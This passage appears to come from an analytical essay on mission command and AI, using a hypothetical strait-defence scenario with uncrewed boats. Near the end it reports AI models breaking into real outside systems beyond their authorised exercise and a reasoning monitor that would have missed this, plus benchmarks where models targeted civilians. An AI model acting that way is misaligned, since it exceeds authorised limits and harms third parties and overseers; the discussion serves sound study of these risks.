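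A simple two-boat case of their model shows how. Let a₁ and a₂ be the effort that the boats put into defence, and m₁ and m₂ the level of threat that each can see, all measured as departures from the usual level. The team's payoff is

2m₁a₁ + 2m₂a₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂.

The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how far the boats duplicate each other's work. If the two threats are independent and equally variable, sharing all information multiplies the best expected payoff by 1/(1 − q²). At q = 0 the boats' tasks are unrelated and sharing adds nothing. At q = 0.5 sharing raises the payoff by a third, and at q = 0.9 it makes the payoff about five times as large. Boat 4 can therefore slow down for a wave without consulting anyone, but it should share its choice of attacker because another boat may choose the same one. The multiplier does not account for the drawbacks of sharing, such as delay.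 A shared picture that arrives 20 seconds late may be less useful than a current view of one attacker.

Finding good local rules is also hard. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and colleagues studied teams whose members each see part of a changing situation and act over a fixed number of steps. They proved that, even for a team of two, no algorithm can find the best set of rules in every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such algorithms do exist when a single decision-maker sees the whole situation.

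Counting the possible rules illustrates the difficulty. Suppose each boat acts four times, chooses between two actions each time, and receives one of two sensor readings between actions. A complete rule specifies an action for each of the 15 situations the boat might be in, so one boat has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible rules. Ten boats have 2¹⁵⁰ possible combinations of rules, a 46-digit number.

This theorem supports central control less than people sometimes claim. It concerns finding the exact best rules in the worst case, and good rules may be much easier to find. It also concerns planning, which engineers can do months ahead on large computers, leaving boat 4 to apply the finished rule in an instant. The theorem does not help a headquarters that lacks a full view of the strait, because the easy case requires a decision-maker who sees everything.

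Engineers often get round the difficulty by training a team centrally and letting its members act separately, which is called centralised training with decentralised execution. In a simulator, the training program can use every boat's position and sensor readings and the result for the whole force. It can detect, for example, that boat 3 wasted a shot because boat 5 had already chosen the same attacker, and adjust boat 3's software accordingly. But each boat's software takes as input only the boat's own sensor readings and any messages it receives, because that is all it will have at sea. Over many simulated fights, the boats can learn conventions, such as "the boat furthest west takes the attacker furthest west", that divide the targets without negotiation.

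These conventions may fail in situations that the simulated fights did not cover. If the training always included ten boats and three are missing in a real fight, the remaining seven may leave gaps where the missing boats would have been. An enemy may also arrive in a pattern that the simulator never produced.

### Wargames and experiments

Clark and colleagues tested their mosaic design, with human command and machine control, in three wargames set in about 2035. In each game two American teams faced the same enemy with forces of roughly equal total capability. The Traditional team had the large, multipurpose units of current plans and did its own planning. The Mosaic team had many smaller units. Its command cell set the strategy, and three planning cells each ran a third of the units using a program called the Controller, which proposed plans.

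In the third and hardest game, the teams had to weaken a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. The Mosaic team reached its objectives after two of the three phases, and the Traditional team never did. The Mosaic team lost more units, but those units cost less than a third as much as the ones the Traditional team lost. The Mosaic team also planned faster and more consistently. The Traditional team spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

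These results are difficult to attribute to any one cause, because the two teams differed in unit size, organisation and software, and the Mosaic team had more people. The enemy followed a script, which the referees could adjust, so the games could not test whether speed and complexity would confuse a live opponent. Clark and colleagues acknowledge all this. They also assumed that engineers had already solved the main problems of supply, communications, machine control and autonomy.

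The Controller was much simpler than the system it represented. Its designers described it in OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019) as "not a true AI, but rather a heuristic". It scored units by how well they fitted the commander's preferences, and estimated their effectiveness with equations that predict losses from each side's numbers and firepower. The designers had made plans in case the players revolted, and were surprised by how readily they accepted its proposals. Some players credited it with features it did not have. The games therefore provide evidence about how people behave when a program offers them ready-made plans, but very little about how well a capable AI would command small units.

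The designers also included a rule that penalised delay. The longer a team took to choose a plan, the less effective its units became, by up to 40 per cent. In a few cases a larger and better force lost because of this penalty. The rule may be realistic, but a game that includes it cannot provide independent evidence that delay loses battles.

In the third game, some of the Traditional team's players had taken part before, and this time they assumed that subordinate crews would work out more for themselves under mission command. The gap between the teams in the number of simultaneous actions narrowed. When the fighting grew harder and losses mounted, the Traditional team went back to planning tactics in detail and slowed down again. Apparently, a team could gain part of the Mosaic team's advantage by delegating more to people, without new software.

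In *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) at RAND, an American research institute, studied the narrower question of whether it helps to divide a force into smaller pieces. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) defines a Colonel Blotto game as one in which two players with limited budgets simultaneously divide their resources among several contests, and the results depend on who sends more to each.

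Suppose the strait has three channels and each side has six boats. The enemy can move only in blocks of three, and sends one block to each of two channels chosen at random. The admiral can send boats singly, and puts four in one channel and one in each of the others. Four boats beat a block of three, and a single boat wins an empty channel. The admiral therefore takes two of the three channels unless both blocks face single boats, which happens a third of the time. The enemy cannot split its boats this way because it can move them only in threes.

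Grana and colleagues found that this kind of advantage shrinks as the forces grow. With 60 boats' worth of force on each side, blocks of three would be a much smaller handicap. Lamb, Grana and O'Donoughue (2021), in *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation*, report that in their model, dividing a force made it more robust to random breakdowns when resources were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. When the units had different capabilities and the contests called for different mixtures of them, dividing the force helped whatever its size.

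These results support buying ten small boats instead of two large ones, but not letting the boats decide for themselves, because a single player on each side of the game allocates everything at once, as a headquarters would. The game also has no clock, so it doesn't penalise slow decisions.

Experiments with the computer game ELICIT compare ways of organising people. Seventeen players each receive four of 68 clues about an invented terrorist plot and must work out who will attack what, where and when. For *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (2007), Leweling and Nissen ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly graduate students with military or government experience. In some sessions the players formed a hierarchy, with one overall leader and four teams, each made up of a team leader and three analysts. Each team could use only its own page of shared clues. In the other sessions the players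 had no leader, and everyone could use every page.

Players in the networked teams answered about nine minutes faster than those in the hierarchies, averaging 0.47 against 0.33 on a scale where 0 is the slowest answer in the experiment and higher scores are faster. Their accuracy was not statistically significantly different (0.69 against 0.66). Some groups could also exchange cards stating their current theories of the plot. This improved accuracy in both kinds of team but slowed only the hierarchies, by about 14 minutes. A group that moved from the network to the hierarchy was over 20 minutes slower in its next session.

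The hierarchy's slower times may come more from hidden clues than from central decisions, because the hierarchy restricted what people could read as well as who reported to whom. The gap in speed may also be less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because they treated 210 answers as separate cases when the answers came from 68 people in four groups, who played together repeatedly and influenced one another.

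In *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen used ELICIT data from seven research sites, including Singapore, Canada, Portugal and the US Military Academy at West Point, to map who had actually communicated with whom. Both the hierarchical teams and the supposedly leaderless ones ended up with a pattern close to a star, in which information flows to one person in the middle. At five of the seven sites, the leaderless teams were more star-like than the hierarchical ones.

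Stanton and colleagues attribute the result to the task. The plot has one fixed answer, and the quickest way to find it is to bring the clues together in one place. Players who were free to organise themselves therefore created a centre. The researchers suggest an experiment with a problem that keeps changing and has no fixed end. That would be a better guide for the strait, where attackers may change course while the boats are still deciding which of them will take which attacker.

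## Giving mission-type orders to machines

Ten boats that can divide ten attackers among themselves still need instructions on which vessels count as attackers and how much to risk in stopping them. Headquarters could write a rule for every case it foresees. Or the admiral could give the boats the kind of order a lieutenant would get, which states an aim and leaves the method open, such as "keep the strait open to merchant ships until 0600".

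A lieutenant would have to work out what the admiral wants from those few words, fill in what they leave out, and notice when the current plan no longer serves the aim. The lieutenant would then choose another method within the limits, or recognise that the choice belongs to the admiral, and would answer for the result either way. Software can do parts of this job well, but whether it can do enough depends largely on what the admiral never writes down.

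### What the order leaves unsaid

Under the U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), an order should never repeat standard procedures or anything "commonly understood by the force". This keeps orders short, and it works because officers have had much the same schooling. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) credits Moltke with developing officers so interchangeable that they could predict one another's actions without communicating. A nine-word order is enough for an officer like that, but somebody has to give the boats the information it leaves out.

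| Event during the night | What a lieutenant would probably do | What software might do with the order alone |
|---|---|---|
| Forty fishing boats drift across the shipping channel | Slow the traffic and lead ships around them | Treat the fishing boats as an obstruction to clear |
| Two attackers miss a tanker and turn away | Let them go, unless they seem likely to return before 0600 | Chase them and leave the tanker uncovered |
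| A neighbouring country's coast guard cutter stops a tanker to inspect it | Keep a distance, hail the cutter and call headquarters | Classify the cutter as an armed vessel blocking a merchant ship |
| A damaged tanker is still in the strait at 0600, with attackers nearby | Stay with it | Stop guarding it |

The cutter is the most dangerous case because it is armed and is blocking a merchant ship, so a literal reading of the order would support firing on it. A lieutenant would know that firing could start a war, and that the admiral did not mention this because no officer would need to be told.

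Whether to chase the retreating attackers is a different problem. Chasing them might prevent a second attack at 0400, or it might draw boats away from the next tanker. Two good lieutenants could disagree about what to do, and the admiral may not have considered the question at all, in which case better software would not help the boats work out what the admiral wants.

Software built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, could probably explain all four cases if asked, because its training text covers fishing fleets, coast guards and the law of the sea. Applying that knowledge at 0300, without a prompt and when its instructions suggest a different action, would be a harder test.

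### Writing intent for software

The admiral can make some of this explicit. Software needs an objective, hard limits, an order of priority for when aims conflict, and rules for when to ask headquarters. McDowell and colleagues, who mostly work at the US Army's research laboratory, imagine a planning system that takes such guidance in ordinary speech. Staff would state an objective, correct a proposed plan ("approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen"), set limits such as staying 800 to 1,000 metres above mountains, and adjust how much each aim counts. The staff and the system could each ask the other for help. The paper does not test a working system.

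For the strait, the admiral's order might become:

- **Objective:** bring as many merchant ships as possible through the strait undamaged before 0600.
- **Hard limits:** do not fire at any vessel with more than a 1 per cent chance of being civilian. Do not fire at a neutral country's government vessels. Do not enter the neighbour's waters.
- **Priority order:** avoid killing civilians, then protect ships in transit, then keep traffic moving, then preserve the boats.
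- **Ask headquarters if:** a coast guard vessel comes within a mile of a merchant ship, traffic stops for more than 20 minutes, or the boats cannot protect a ship without breaking a limit.

The software's behaviour depends on how the objective is worded. If it only minimises damage to merchant ships, it can succeed by turning every ship back, which closes the strait. If it only maximises the number of ships that get through, it can do better by hurrying them past an attack. The version above combines the two aims but doesn't specify how many undamaged ships would make up for one damaged ship.

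One way to handle conflicts between goals is to score each outcome. Suppose each merchant ship that gets through earns 1 point and each fishing boat sunk loses 20. A shot that sinks a fishing boat but clears the way for 25 ships then scores 5 points, so the software should take it. An admiral would reject that trade. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't solve the problem, because the score would still justify sinking the boat if that let more than 1,000 ships through.

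A strict ranking, in which no number of ships can outweigh a civilian life, avoids this trade, but it would stop the boats from ever firing, because every shot at sea has some chance of killing a civilian. The admiral therefore has to choose a threshold for the probability that a target is civilian. If the boats fire at 30 vessels during the night, each with a 1 per cent chance of being civilian, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vessel is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent, assuming that the errors are independent. A threshold of 0.1 per cent reduces this to about 3 per cent, but the boats would then hold fire against more real attackers. A human officer can work with a phrase such as "reasonably certain" without ever stating a number, but somebody must choose the number for software and may have to defend it later.

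Orders that tell a machine when to consult its commander also need a rule for when no answer comes. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one partly hidden by trees. The commander orders it to put concealment ahead of speed, to report back if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to send a notification with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle first slows down because it is raising dust. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it sends only a short report. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves afterwards.

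Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as mission command working as it should. This is reasonable in the story, because waiting by the tree might have killed the soldier. But the same design would be alarming in the strait. If the boats could relax the ban on entering the neighbour's waters whenever headquarters failed to reply, an enemy could lift the ban by jamming the link. The order should therefore specify which limits the boats may relax when headquarters does not reply. These can include journey time, but not the need for permission to fire on a coast guard cutter.

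Armed forces check that a subordinate has understood an order by asking for a "backbrief", in which the subordinate explains the task and the plan. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) warns that without regular backbriefs "two battles will be fought", the one the commander imagines and the real one. The vehicle in the story confirms the mission, the route and the main limits in its backbrief. That is useful, but a program can repeat an order accurately without being able to apply it.

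The U.S. Army manual includes a better example, from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and push into enemy territory, but left the method to him. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Grant did not spell this out in the passage of his letter that appears in the manual. Sherman showed that he had grasped the purpose by inferring it from Grant's wish to make all the armies work together. The admiral could test the boats similarly by running them through simulated cases that the order does not mention, including the one with the cutter, and comparing their choices with what he or she would have wanted.

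### The six principles

Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, argued that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human" use. One reason he gave, according to a summary by AUSA, the US Army's professional association, is that military theorists had never imagined armed robots. He also argued that machines do not understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice. Hepworth and colleagues list his ratings of the individual principles alongside their own, which are more favourable.

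| Principle | Does it apply to machines? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues justify the changes largely with their story of the ground vehicle. The story illustrates what a principle would look like in a machine, but it is not evidence that a machine would behave that way. They chose the story's conditions, in which the vehicle could get round a tree only by a 7 per cent detour and the casualty remained stable.

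**Mutual trust.** Both ratings are "no" because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander. The Australian Defence Force wants subordinates to trust that their commander will support them after an honest mistake, because otherwise they will not use their initiative. A machine does not need this reassurance because it has no career at risk. But the Australian Defence Force also obliges subordinates to act according to its ethical principles and their own conscience, so a commander who gives a bad order may hear an objection from them, whereas software will object only to what its designers have prepared it to recognise.

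The commander also needs different evidence to trust a machine than to trust an officer. An officer who can plan a complicated raid can almost certainly read a chart, so success at hard tasks is a fair guide to easier ones. AI systems are less consistent. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, gives an example from the records of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. If the admiral watched the boats defeat a complex attack, that would therefore be weak evidence that they can recognise a fishing net.

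Hepworth and colleagues say that machines can share an understanding with people, because a machine can have a working model of the mission, its objectives and its limits even if it doesn't understand them as a person does. That is a sensible definition for military purposes, since the admiral cares about what the boats do. But they also write that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", so their claim is a forecast. For now, the admiral can check how the boats behave in cases that someone has thought to test, and has to hope that they behave the same way in others.

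The ratings for commander's intent and mission orders rest on the same reasoning. Intent supplies objectives and limits, a mission order leaves out the method, and optimisation software searches for a method that meets the objectives within the limits. The match is real and explains why the idea appeals to engineers, but it covers only the part of the order that the admiral wrote down, and the purpose of intent is to guide people when that part no longer fits the situation. Somebody must still put the intent, the limits and the available actions into a form a machine can use, as Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge, and this is most of the work in the cases of the cutter and the retreating attackers.

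**Disciplined initiative.** The evidence for this "yes" is the detour, which showed initiative because the vehicle's designers had not specifically programmed it. It is harder to say whether the detour was disciplined, because the vehicle went past a limit and the commander decided only afterwards that this had served the mission. If the detour had led into an ambush, the same action would look like disobedience. The vehicle needs a reliable way to determine, before it acts, which departures the commander would approve.

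**Risk acceptance** is the only one of the six principles that Bunker also rated a plain "yes". Hepworth and colleagues argue that machines suit it because they can quantify risks and present options with the likely consequences of each. In their story, however, the vehicle calculates the risks of three routes, much as a good staff officer would, and it is the commander who compares them, picks one and accepts the risk.

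The Australian Defence Force writes that extending trust to subordinates involves "accepting personal risk" and taking responsibility for their actions. A commander who accepts a risk may lose a command, face a court martial or live with having killed fishermen. An uncrewed boat faces none of these consequences. The War on the Rocks essay is far more enthusiastic about machine subordinates, but it also says that people should own every risk.

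A machine can accept risk in a weaker sense, by acting under uncertainty instead of freezing, and by doing so consistently when tired officers would not. The 1 per cent threshold lets the boats do this, but the admiral chose it and the boats only apply it. More accurate ratings would be "yes" for estimating risk and for acting within a level that a person has set, and "no" for accepting it.

A machine's ability to estimate risk is useful only if its estimates are right. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the vessels the software clears as targets are civilian, testers would need about 300 independent cases without a mistake. They could collect these in exercises, but the result would be out of date if an enemy then began disguising attackers as fishing boats. The watch officer's screen would still show an estimate of, say, 0.8 per cent, and it would look as precise as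 before.

The self-sacrifice Bunker discusses can also allow restraint. A lieutenant in a small boat may fire early at an approaching skiff because the crew's lives are at stake. A boat with nobody aboard can wait until the skiff's purpose is clear, and the admiral can accept losing it. Payne notes in the otherwise sceptical 2015 article *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* that it can be better to lose a robot than to kill the wrong people. This is a good reason to send machines, but the boats will wait only if the priority order puts their own survival last.

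### Evidence on initiative

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The instructions did not state which systems belonged to the exercise.

Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers re-ran parts of this incident with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Another model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most of the re-runs. Anthropic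 found no attempt by the models to hide what had happened and no goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The models thus showed plenty of initiative but too little discipline. They kept to their aim but misjudged the situation in a way that let them continue, whereas commanders usually worry that a machine will pursue some aim of its own. A hard limit gives weak protection against this error, because the ban on firing at civilian vessels applies only to vessels the software judges likely to be civilian. If the software tends to interpret doubtful evidence in favour of completing its task, a boat can comply with the ban as written and still fire at fishermen.

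One remedy is to have a separate program, with no part in the mission, identify vessels from the sensor data rather than from the first program's account. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because it judged from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

In a simulated test based on these events, the model responsible for the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Armed boats would differ from ordinary use in a similar way, because they would have orders to attack. However, the rates would not carry over to boats, because the models were working on computer networks for hours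 at a time.

Recent tests of language models on military questions mostly examine whether the models follow rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 prompts based on sources such as the law of war, and found that they varied substantially in how well they followed military doctrine. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found that closed models consistently did better than open ones. The open models' reasoning deteriorated severely in complex terrain and when one side was much stronger than the other.

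These results matter because a model that breaks the law of war in a simulation is unfit to receive a mission-type order. But a model could pass all three tests and still mishandle the case of the retreating attackers, where both choices may be lawful. To test whether a model follows the admiral's intent, researchers could give it the order, let it make a plan, and then introduce an event that makes the plan pointless. They could give the same problem to ten lieutenants and ask the admiral to judge all the answers without knowing which came from the model. If the lieutenants also disagreed with one another, the order would be at least partly at fault.

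### Whether to treat machines as subordinates

The War on the Rocks essay makes the optimists' case in its most practical form. Its author, who has led American cyber missions, has since 2023 run dozens of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) on home computers to find underpriced computer hardware. The essay argues that people should treat such systems as commanders treat subordinates, by finding out what they can do, explaining the purpose, setting limits and checking the results. It rejects the word "use" because people who use a tool expect it to work. A system that acts for hours without supervision needs the attention a commander gives a subordinate, whatever one thinks the system is. The essay points out that the US Army officially classes its mine-detecting dogs as tools but still gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

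The essay recommends that commanders qualify agents on real tasks, much as they certify units, and observe how they perform when cut off from headquarters. This is good advice even for someone who rejects the word "subordinate". However, the home experiment is weak evidence for armed boats, because an agent that misreads its owner's intent there only leaves the owner with a bad graphics card and instructions to rewrite. The author describes learning to give intent by first failing at it, and the admiral cannot learn that way with live weapons among fishing boats. The essay also recommends models that units can run and control themselves. At present these are open models, the group that did worse in *WARBENCH*.

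Answerability is the harder problem. In June 2026 a US national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to ensure that such systems "respect the chain of command". The essay argues that respect requires the ability to follow a rule or break it, which subordinates have and tools lack. It also concedes that agents are not answerable as people are. On this account, an agent is a subordinate that can break rules but that nobody can hold to account for doing so. Armed forces give lieutenants discretion partly because they can court-martial them. The essay proposes that the human commander own all the risk, but this gives the commander a reason to delegate less. Fazekas (2023), in *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, expects that the AI will in any case get little credit when an operation succeeds and may well become a scapegoat when one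 fails.

Payne's objection concerns the commander more than the machine, because people often discover what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold. Suppose that boat 4 lawfully sinks an attacking skiff at 0200 and its camera shows that the crew were teenagers. The admiral may now prefer to close the strait for the night, although the order did not allow for that. No one could have written this preference into the boats' instructions at midnight, because the admiral did not yet have it.

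A human lieutenant cannot read the admiral's mind either, but one who saw the same pictures would probably guess that the admiral's view had changed, and would stop to ask. The optimist can reply that one message would update all ten boats at once, faster than anyone could brief ten lieutenants. Payne's objection therefore matters most when the link is down or the fight is over before a message can arrive. The argument for machine speed is also strongest in those conditions, and Payne accepts that pausing for guidance is a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines do not pause. Payne nevertheless opposes trying to ban such weapons, partly because adversaries are unlikely to cooperate.

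Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) starts from Boyd's decision cycle. Boyd considered the most important step to be orienting, in which people make sense of what they see through their culture, experience and knowledge of the situation. Johnson argues that machine learning extends patterns from past data, while people in a new situation can look for the best explanation and improvise. War constantly produces new situations, because an enemy who is losing under the existing rules will try to change them. Mission command also depends on unspoken communication between officers, and Johnson doubts that machines can take part in it.

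The claim about new situations is dated, because Johnson was writing about software with fixed training data that did well at narrow, well-defined tasks. According to the War on the Rocks essay, models in 2023 had even odds of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes, and the best models now have even odds on tasks that take the expert more than 16 hours. Long tasks usually include surprises. But most of them also have a result that someone can check, and nobody can give the boats a verified correct response to the cutter.

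Johnson also argues that tactical decisions can have strategic effects, so restricting machines to small decisions does not restrict the consequences. The decision to fire one burst at one vessel is as small as any in the strait, but if the vessel is the cutter, firing causes a crisis between two governments. A more capable boat would make this mistake less often, but the admiral would still have given it a decision whose importance depends on politics ashore, which its sensors cannot detect.

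Military doctrine already allows for this. The Australian Defence Force prefers mission command but accepts detailed orders where "miscalculation could be calamitous", and the U.S. Army lists legal and ethical ambiguity among the factors that affect how tightly to control subordinates. A commander can also combine mission command and detailed orders in one operation. Before the attack on the French village of Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash wanted tanks to lead, but he let his subordinates choose an infantry attack behind a moving artillery barrage. Once the fighting began, he insisted that everyone follow the agreed plan. Monash gave his subordinates freedom at one stage and restricted it at the next, but the admiral could divide the strait order by subject. The boats would choose their own patrol pattern, spacing and targets among confirmed attackers, but the order would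 forbid them to fire on a coast guard vessel, whatever their software inferred about the order's aim.

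## Whether AI moves decisions up to headquarters or down to units

So far, the boats have had a close view of each vessel, while headquarters has had a wide view and a staff to analyse it. AI is changing both advantages, and people who study command disagree about the result. Some expect decisions to move up to headquarters. Robert Bateman, writing in the US Army magazine *ARMOR* in 1996, predicted that mission command would end with the last company command without digital equipment. Others expect decisions to move down, because small units will be able to do analysis that once needed a staff.

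### Why decisions might move up

Earlier, the link was too slow to carry boat 4's video, so the nets on the skiff's deck could be detected only on the boat. Software on the boat can now analyse the video and send a line of text instead. Suppose live video from ten boats needs 20 million bits per second. A 200-byte report on each of 40 vessels, updated every 2 seconds, needs 32,000 bits per second. The watch officer can then read "nets on deck" beside a fishing boat's symbol.

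A program ashore can combine those reports with the tanker timetable and plan for all ten boats at once, which also stops them from chasing the same attacker. The admiral can check on boat 4 at any moment, and will find it hard to resist doing so. If the boat makes a mistake that the admiral could see on screen, people will ask why the admiral did not step in. After the admiral has stepped in a few times, the officer on the patrol ship will start waiting for it to happen again.

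Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want AI to strengthen mission command, but they concede that better visibility can tempt senior leaders to supervise every tactical decision. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay in The Defence Horizon Journal, quotes a similar observation by the French Army that centralising digital tools and bureaucratic complexity can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative.

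Decisions can also move up without any meddling, when a plan needs forces that no single junior officer commands. Colonel John Ohlund leads the team that develops the US Air Force's battle management software. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, he explains that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and so must "package the options for the general". Ohlund wants computers to do that work. Suppose the software finds that the best way to stop a skiff is for boat 4 to approach while a unit ashore jams the skiff's radio. The officer on the patrol ship commands the boat but not the jammer, so someone who commands both must approve the plan. The more such combinations the software finds, the more decisions will go to senior officers.

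### Why decisions might move down

Commanders have staffs because one person cannot read every report, compare routes and track fuel while running a fight. A junior officer cut off from headquarters loses that help, so Clark and colleagues wanted software to provide it. A computer on the patrol ship could now estimate where each vessel will be in ten minutes and compare ways to cover the tankers. It would keep working under jamming, when a program ashore has lost contact with the boats.

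Small staffs are also harder to find and destroy. Matei and Reed argue that the war in Ukraine has shown how vulnerable large headquarters are, and they expect AI to reduce the number of support personnel that senior staff officers need. They also cite a simulation run by engineering students at West Point, in which AI decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. This saving is useful, but it doesn't show whether a junior officer with the software could do without the staff.

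Both predictions assume that analysis is becoming easier to produce, but they differ on what kept decisions where they were. Easier analysis should move decisions down if units lacked analysis, while easier reporting should move them up if headquarters lacked detail. Both shortages existed in the strait and in Ukraine, where the DELTA system gives the whole military a cloud-based picture of the battlefield. A general can use such a system to watch a platoon closely, and a platoon can use it to get analysis done far away, but people still have to decide who may act on the information.

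### Switching between the two

The Defence Horizon Journal essay argues that a force should adjust its degree of centralisation during an operation. Headquarters might control the opening closely, give units more freedom as the fighting becomes complicated, and briefly take back control to coordinate a decisive effort. The essay predicts more centralisation at the higher levels of command and more local initiative in combat, with different kinds of AI supporting each.

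In the strait, headquarters might run the patrol line until 0100, when attackers appear and the boats start choosing their own targets. At 0130 a coast guard cutter arrives, and headquarters takes back all decisions to fire in the northern half. Everyone must know when each change takes effect. If only five of the ten boats receive the 0130 message, those five will wait for permission while the rest keep shooting. Whoever takes over also needs current information, including what the previous decision-maker was about to do.

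An officer who has spent six months carrying out instructions from shore is badly prepared to take charge. The essay states that forces cannot build the necessary trust once fighting has started, and calls for sustained investment in training, education and doctrine. This suggests that a force should practise decentralised command more often than it expects to need it, because headquarters can withdraw a decision right within a minute if the link works, but developing a competent subordinate takes far longer.

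The switching view is sensible, but it doesn't address the most awkward question, who decides when to switch. The essay classifies possible arrangements by degree of centralisation, level of command and type of AI, but gives no rule for choosing among them. If the admiral can take back any decision at any time, the boats can act freely only while the admiral stays calm. Writing down the conditions beforehand would help. For example, the boats could choose their own targets whenever three or more attackers are within 2,000 metres of a tanker and no government vessel is nearby.

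### Condensing reports and distilling guidance

Matei and Reed propose a way for AI to serve both headquarters and units. They argue that mission command works best when abundant detail flows up to headquarters and short statements of intent flow down to units. They draw on research into information overload, which found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

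Their framework has two steps. "Condensation" turns raw video, reports and sensor data into an organised database. For instance, software might label the vehicles in drone footage and record how people, places and events are connected. "Distillation" then searches the database for answers to the commander's most important questions and produces a short recommendation. In their example, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander receives one message that the main supply route is compromised, with a recommendation to switch to another within four hours.

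In a system designed by Gilles Desclaux, Damien Marion and Bernard Claverie, the commander and staff first choose three to five questions. Simple rules trigger an alert for something like a damaged bridge, while people and software work together on harder matters, such as a change in the enemy's posture. Staff check the alerts for accuracy and adjust the thresholds.

Whoever decides what goes into a summary can steer a decision that formally belongs to someone else. Suppose the admiral asks which vessels are closing on a tanker, whether attackers are gathering and which boats are low on fuel. The officer on the patrol ship then receives a message reading "Contact 17 probably hostile, four minutes from tanker, boat 4 best placed." The officer is free to choose the response, but someone else has chosen the questions, the threshold for "probably" and the facts to leave out. If the message omits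 the fishing cooperative's call about an unlit boat, the officer has little reason to doubt it. The admiral has a similar problem, because none of the three questions concerns a coast guard cutter.

In Matei and Reed's version of mission command, tactical teams see only the information that supports rapid initiative within the commander's intent, while higher headquarters can see everything. This is in tension with the doctrine they quote, which calls for shared understanding. A subordinate who must notice that the plan no longer fits may need a fact that nobody thought relevant. Human staffs summarise too, and Matei and Reed keep final authority with human commanders, but the Mitchell Institute's advice to share information tightly and leave judgement to subordinates is safer on this point.

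Staff who review alerts can find false alerts more easily than missing ones, so the officer on the patrol ship should be able to open the reports behind a summary. An exercise could also give one crew the summaries and another the full reports, then compare what they do. Matei and Reed suggest several ways to measure the flow of information, such as the time needed to turn raw data into something usable. They would also track how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, as a sign of trust, but this measure could hide the problem because the watch officer who approved 200 proposals without reading them would get a perfect score.

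### Trials of headquarters software

The most detailed public figures on planning software come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In each, software teams spend about two weeks building tools with military operators in Las Vegas, and the Air Force tests the tools on simulated problems. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, linked three kinds of tool so that each passed its output to the next.

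| Trial | Task | People without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole action, including support such as refuelling | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify possible actions, match weapons, then plan | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |

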